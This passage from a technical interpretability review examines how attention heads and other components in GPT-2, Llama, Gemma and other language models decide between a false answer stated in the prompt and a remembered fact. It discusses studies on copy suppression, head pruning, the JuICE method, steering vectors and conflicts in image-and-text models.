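For each prompt, one would record how much the head adds to the stated answer and to the remembered answer, compared with its average contribution to a fixed list of unrelated words. This comparison avoids the ambiguity between logits and probabilities. One would also trace each contribution to the earlier position it comes from. *Summing Up the Facts*, a study of factual recall, does this by extending direct logit attribution to split a head's output by source token. It shows that some "mixed heads" combine two separate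 contributions from different tokens. This matters for copy regulation because a head could lower a word's score through the attribute position and raise it through another, which Campregher and colleagues' intervention would not have detected.

The hypotheses then make different predictions for a head that favours the truth:

| Hypothesis | Stated answer, when false | Stated answer, when true | Remembered answer, after a falsehood |
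|---|---|---|---|
| Recall promotion | About zero | Raised | Raised |
| Selective counterfactual suppression | Lowered | About zero | About zero |
| General copy suppression | Lowered | Lowered | About zero |
| Copy regulation | Lowered | Raised | About zero |
| Mixed roles | Raised | Raised | Raised more than the stated answer |

The comparison also has to allow for how confident the model is before the head acts, since a general suppressor should lower a more strongly predicted word by more. Suppose p is the stated answer's score at the input to the head's layer, and T is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. One can then fit

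c = a + b·p + g·T

where c is what the head adds to the stated answer. General copy suppression predicts that b is negative and g is about zero. A positive g would mean that the head treats true copies more gently than equally well-predicted false ones. Full selectivity would bring c close to zero for true statements, and copy regulation would make it positive.

If g turned out positive, the formula for cₜ would help locate the cause. If the head attended less to true statements, Aᵢⱼ would be smaller, which points to its QK circuit. If it attended equally but wrote something different, xⱼVO would change, which points to information that earlier layers had stored at the attribute position.

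Prompts about made-up products would settle whether a head detects contradictions or suppresses copying by default, stopping only when the model's stored facts support the copied word. If the prompt states that Google developed a product that doesn't exist, the statement is false, but the model has no stored fact that contradicts it. A head that detects contradictions should therefore leave the prediction of "Google" unchanged, while one that suppresses copying by default should lower it.

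## Conflicts between context and memory in larger models

Multiplying two attention weights by five makes GPT-2 small output "Apple" on about half of the conflict prompts. In 2025, Dotsinski and colleagues looked for similarly influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger, newer model from Meta, with much less success.

### Llama 3.1 8B

Only one head, L27H20, strongly favoured the false answer. Support for the true answer was spread over many heads, with L28H15 and L31H14 contributing the most. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off L27H20 and, separately, multiplied the attention weights of L28H15 and L31H14 by five. They describe both changes as only mildly effective, with the share of true answers rising from 15% to 22%. If nearly all the remaining answers were the false one, the odds of a true answer grew by a factor of about 1.6. The equivalent strengthening in GPT-2 small multiplied the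 odds by about 16.

Dotsinski and colleagues offer two explanations. The work may be spread across more heads in Llama, so that none is very specialised, or specialised heads may exist that the logit lens fails to find. About half of each answer's final logit appears only in the last layer. They could not explain this, and it may point to a process their method doesn't capture. The lens would also miss a head that works through later layers. They suggest trying the tuned lens or a circuit search. Self-repair could also explain why switching off L27H20 had so little effect.

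An older experiment on Llama 2 also found many components contributing to the same behavior. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-chat to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade it to give the correct answer, which often made it give a wrong one. They split the model into more than 1,000 components and ranked them by how much each helped to block the correct answer. About 35 were enough to reproduce the full effect. These components worked in different ways, and many relied on faulty rules of thumb. The researchers exploited one of these rules with a handwritten prompt they named "The California Attack".

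In that experiment, the model suppressed a true answer because of an instruction, so the result doesn't favour any of the five hypotheses about conflict prompts. If the instruction named the forbidden word, general copy suppressors could have been among the 35 components. Together with the 2025 results on Llama 3.1, the experiment makes it less likely that every large model has a close equivalent of L10H7.

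### Pruning memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that removing heads could change most of a model's answers. They studied eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

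They first switched off MLPs and attention blocks in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and found that the attention blocks in the middle and late layers were crucial at the last position. They then blocked attention from that position to other parts of the prompt. On prompts where the model answered from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. Blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less likely, which suggests that the model retrieved the remembered answer from the subject. L10H7, by contrast, attends mainly to the false answer.

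Next, they used gradients to find the heads that mattered most for each answer, and read the outputs of the top 5% with the logit lens. The top token in a memory head's output was the remembered answer much more often than the answer in the prompt, and context heads showed the reverse. This is some of the best evidence for recall promotion, because it shows what the heads write, not just the gap between two answers.

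To choose heads for removal, Jin and colleagues used a different method, *path patching*, which isolates one head at a time:

1. Run the model on the conflict prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it again with a placeholder for unknown words in place of "Rome", and save the outputs again.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed to its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

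That head's score is the change in the gap between the two answers. The other heads are fixed, so they can't compensate. A similar procedure scores heads for the remembered answer. The full method, PH3, then zeroes the outputs of the heads that most oppose the desired source.

| Model | Memory answers, before | After pruning for memory | Context answers, before | After pruning for context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
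| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% | 98.1% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

Across all eight models, pruning raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. But telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory lowered its share from 59.2% to 12.5%. Pruning the same heads also increased memory answers for other kinds of fact, though by less. When GPT-2 XL had to name the country a place belongs to, pruning raised the share from 37.2% to 50.9%.

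The scoring method makes it hard to tell what the pruned heads do. A head that retrieves "Paris" from the subject would write roughly the same thing whether the prompt contains "Rome" or the placeholder, so its score would be near zero, while a head that suppresses "Rome" would get a clearly negative score. The heads that PH3 prunes to make a model follow the context may therefore include copy suppressors as well as heads that recall facts.

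Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity" during a conflict. They also warned that these heads could have other functions, and that removing them could harm the model in ways the study had not tested.

### Heads that switch sides

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether the division into memory heads and context heads holds across different kinds of conflict. They built a dataset, ParaConflict, that covers world capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. Each fact appears in a plain prompt with no conflict, a prompt with one false sentence, and a prompt with a coherent paragraph of false evidence. Models almost always give the false answer when the prompt includes the paragraph.

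The researchers first removed whole attention blocks and MLPs from Gemma, a small Google model, and tested it on the prompts about capitals. Removing almost any of them made the remembered answer less likely on plain prompts and more likely after a false paragraph. With a single false sentence, the results were mixed. Only six of the 26 attention blocks and one of the 26 MLPs made the remembered answer more likely in all three cases when removed.

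They then ranked individual heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the false answer after a single false sentence. The table shows the top four heads and the effect of removing them after a false paragraph.

| Head removed | False answer, one sentence | True answer, one sentence | False answer, paragraph | True answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
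| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

All four heads favoured memory when the prompt contained one false sentence. After a paragraph, L9H3 and L13H5 favoured the context. Li and colleagues called the four "context heads" in an early version of the paper but "memory heads" in the conference version, which matches the numbers.

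The other two heads look more like suppressors of the false answer. Removing L8H0 after a single sentence raised the false answer's probability by 0.18 but lowered the true answer's by only 0.03, so most of the added probability came from other words. A head that lowers the false answer without promoting the true one would produce this pattern, although other kinds of head could too.

The reversal of L9H3 and L13H5 is the best evidence for mixed roles, but both heads are near the middle of the network, so later layers could cause it. For example, a head might carry the information that the prompt asks for France's capital. Later layers could use this to recall "Paris" when the context is weak and to find "Rome" when a paragraph supports it. The head would then have a single function that promotes different answers in different prompts.

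The small changes in the table should also be read with caution. Removing L15H6 reportedly lowered the true answer's probability by 0.04 after a paragraph, but elsewhere the paper gives that answer's starting probability as 0.03, so the two figures can't come from the same set of prompts.

Removing more heads did not always help more. After a false paragraph, the best single removal raised the target answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three heads raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing any one of them alone helped. Li and colleagues suggest that removing early heads changes the input to later ones, which then behave differently.

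### A toy model with one mixed head

Li and colleagues also showed mathematically how one head could both recall facts and copy from context. Their toy model has two layers with one head each. The first head tags each token with the one before it, as in an ordinary induction circuit. The second head performs both functions with the same weights. Its QK circuit can attend to the token to be copied, with strength C₁, or to the subject of a fact, with strength C₂. Its OV circuit raises the logit of the copied token by C₃ or that of the remembered answer by C₄.

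Attention grows exponentially with these strengths, so the model gives the remembered answer when

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise copies. If C₁ is 3, C₂ is 2 and the other two constants are 1, the two sides are about 20 and 7. The model copies, although the same head also raises the remembered answer. This is a mixed role in the strict sense, since one head writes both answers to the output.

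A proof in a simplified setting shows that training can produce a single head that combines recall and copying, but it doesn't show that such heads are common. A real model has hundreds of heads, so recall and copying can happen in separate ones.

The toy model also shows how removing heads to recover the remembered answer can backfire. When copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. But the second head relies on the first to locate the token to copy. Removing only the first makes the second attend to the subject instead and write the remembered answer. Removing both heads removes that answer too.

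### Running the model twice

To avoid this, Li and colleagues developed *Just Run Twice* (JuICE). It first scales each head up or down on a few example prompts and measures how this changes the probability of the desired answer. It discards any head whose scaling lowers that probability in any conflict type, and keeps the best of the rest, for example the top five. The main experiments used only four examples for this search.

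The model then runs twice on each new prompt. The first run is unaltered, and JuICE saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of each saved output:

new output = h₂ + β · h₁

Here h₁ is the head's output in the first run, h₂ is its output in the second run, and β is positive for heads being strengthened and negative for heads being weakened. An ordinary intervention would scale h₂, which interventions on earlier heads may already have changed. In the toy model, JuICE subtracts the second head's original, mostly copied output and leaves its new, recalled output in place.

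The table gives the average percentage of true answers over the six subjects. "One pass" chooses heads as JuICE does but runs the model only once. The PH3 results use heads chosen with 200 examples.

| Model | Prompt | Unaltered | PH3 | One pass | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | No conflict | 78.1 | 61.2 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| | False sentence | 11.3 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| | False paragraph | 0.2 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
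| Llama 2 7B | No conflict | 82.5 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| | False sentence | 25.9 | 82.0 | 74.4 | 82.5 |
| | False paragraph | 0.2 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | No conflict | 78.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| | False sentence | 11.0 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| | False paragraph | 0.4 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |

The heads for JuICE were chosen using only prompts about capitals, but they also worked on the other five subjects. In tests on Gemma, changing the number of examples, the number of heads or the scaling factors made little difference. JuICE could also make models follow the context more. On five tasks where the model should follow the context over its memory, it raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 43.4% to 66.8%.

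Scaling a small number of heads raised true answers from 11% to 84% in Llama 3, so the closely related Llama 3.1 8B probably has influential heads too, despite the weak effects found there. Li and colleagues found the Llama 3 heads by changing each head and measuring how the answer changed, whereas Dotsinski and colleagues relied on the logit lens. This supports the explanation that the lens missed important heads. But the two teams also used different prompts and interventions, and a head can have a strong effect through later layers without being a specialised recall head or suppressor.

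On some subjects, JuICE produced more correct answers despite a conflict than the unaltered model gives without one. Llama 3 named the right author for 55.6% of books on plain prompts, but for 92.3% when JuICE countered a false sentence. An instruction to answer from memory also raised its score after a false sentence, to 77.7%, with no changes to any head. The plain prompt must therefore understate what the model can recall, and much of JuICE's gain probably comes from the form of the prompt rather than from improved recall.

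JuICE's success also shows that the mixed-roles hypothesis can't apply to every influential head. The method leaves out heads that switch between favoring context and favoring memory, so it would have no heads to scale if all the influential ones did this.

### What decides which source wins

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' 2023 work on capital cities with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and used ParaConflict to add other subjects. Their results show how much the conflict depends on the model and the prompt, but can't distinguish the five hypotheses, because they measured the models' answers without altering any heads.

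Larger models relied on memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all subjects, partly because small models have not memorized some of the facts. Even without a false statement in the prompt, no Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters or fewer could name any of the book authors, so they had no memory for the false statement to override.

Yu and colleagues had found that when the context contradicts a memorized fact about a country, models are more likely to answer from memory if the country is mentioned often in their training data. This effect appeared in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more text may store even rare facts securely, though the researchers had to estimate how often each country appears in the training data.

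Post-training had no consistent effect on how often models answered from memory. The instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 gave memory answers 21 percentage points more often than the base versions, while those of Qwen3 gave them 13 points less often.

The wording of the question could matter more than any of these factors. When a direct question followed the false statement, Qwen3-14B never favoured the remembered capital. It favoured the remembered capital 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, and 71% of the time when the prompt repeated the false statement's opening word for word. GPT-2 small showed the opposite pattern, copying far more after a repetition than after a question.

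Ordinary induction also can't explain some results for older models. In Pythia-2.8B, adding 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of copied answers from 29% to 93%. Moving the false statement after that text, right before the question, reduced the share to about 41%. If induction heads favoured recent text, this move should have increased copying. The effect of unrelated text varied in other model families, sometimes making memory answers more common.

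Replacing the false sentence with a coherent false passage from ParaConflict had a more consistent effect, increasing copied answers in all 31 models by a median of 19 points. In Pythia models, repeating the false sentence once more raised copying to between 85% and 97%.

Commercial systems also follow false statements. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already answered the question and then saw the false statement as a new source, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Many of the questions were about obscure facts, so the models may sometimes have had no firm memory of the answer. The study doesn't look inside the models, but it shows that the conflict still occurs in larger models.

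### Steering towards copying or recall

The 2026 paper *To Copy or Not to Copy* intervenes on the residual stream instead of on heads. It places a false answer in two kinds of sentence, one about the subject of the question and one unrelated to it. It then averages the model's internal vectors for each kind over 7,642 examples and takes the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the residual stream pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards copying.

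Pushing towards copying worked with a scaling factor of 3 at any of the three positions tested, with little loss of fluency. Pushing towards memory required a factor of 30, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the text noticeably less fluent. For these reasons, the paper describes copying as easier to induce than recall, but this doesn't mean that copying succeeded more often. In Gemma 2 2B, the best rates on one set of questions were 66% for restoring the remembered answer and 34% for inducing copying.

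The researchers also used different prompts for the two directions. They tested recall with a direct, authoritative false statement and copying with a vague mention of the false answer. They also instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if it was there. Both choices could contribute to the asymmetry.

When the added vector successfully pushed the model towards memory, attention to the false answer fell, attention to the subject rose, and the remembered answer became more likely than the false one. This agrees with the general idea that blocking copying allows the model to give a remembered answer. It doesn't favour recall promotion or any of the suppression hypotheses, because the vector changes the input to many heads at once and doesn't show what any one of them normally does.

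### When two memories conflict

Copy suppression can't explain every conflict, because sometimes neither answer is in the prompt. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such cases by training four models on contradictory biographies of invented people. Two versions of a biography might name different universities, for example. The researchers then asked the model to complete a sentence about where the person studied. They also trained the models on contradictory statements about real people and events.

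For each case, they used the logit lens to find the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, and tried several ways of switching the model from one answer to the other. JuICE, which strengthens the heads for the desired answer, changed between 84% and 99% of the answers about invented people, depending on the model, and between 48% and 78% of those about real subjects. This supports recall promotion's claim that strengthening heads can bring out a stored answer, since there was no copied answer to suppress. But it doesn't establish that the same heads restore facts when a prompt contradicts them.

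Many heads contributed strongly to both answers. After Pham and colleagues removed these from each group of 30, an average of 7 to 14 remained for invented people and 5 to 11 for real subjects. The shared heads may have mixed roles, here involving two memories rather than memory and context. More simply, they may also raise the scores of universities in general, which would contribute to both answers without helping to choose between them. JuICE worked better when it used only the heads specific to one answer, which suggests that the shared heads had interfered.

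Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general. In each model, they found 5 to 27 heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a copy of the model trained without the contradictions changed 3% to 29% of the answers about real subjects and 5% to 52% of those about invented people. They conclude that a single universal circuit is unlikely and that different circuits probably retrieve the competing facts. However, their search was fairly coarse and covered only attention heads, so MLPs could still play a part.

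### Text and images

A model can also resolve a conflict by weakening the memory instead of the copied answer. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found evidence of this in models that process both text and images. They gave each model a false written statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about its subject by name or with a picture. They used only cases where the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact.

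Most of the seven models relied on memory more when given a picture than when given a name. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time for names and 83% for pictures. The gap varied widely between models and questions, and was mostly absent in Gemma 3 27B.

Three experiments on smaller models suggest a cause. In the first, the researchers removed groups of five MLPs at the positions of the name or picture. This made memory answers much less likely for pictures but had less effect for names, so the MLPs were retrieving the fact mainly when the input was a picture.

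The researchers then stopped the positions of the name from attending to the false statement. This made answers from memory much more likely, but most of the change disappeared when they restored the MLPs' original outputs. Attention to the statement had therefore been weakening the MLPs' recall. The same intervention had little effect on pictures.

Finally, Paraselli and colleagues took the model's internal representation of the picture from a late layer, where the model has largely worked out what the picture shows, and inserted it into the first layer. Answers from memory fell to near the rate for names. They conclude that a model usually recognises a picture too late for the false statement to suppress its recall.

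None of the five hypotheses describes this mechanism. L10H7 acts near the end of the network, where it lowers the score of a copied word. These attention layers act much earlier and reduce recall, which makes the false answer more likely. The two findings are compatible because a later head could still suppress copying in the same model.

Paraselli and colleagues describe the early attention layers as detecting a conflict. But every written statement in their benchmark is false, as in the original GPT-2 experiments. The layers might therefore weaken recall whenever the context contains an answer, true or false. Repeating the attention test with true statements would help settle this.
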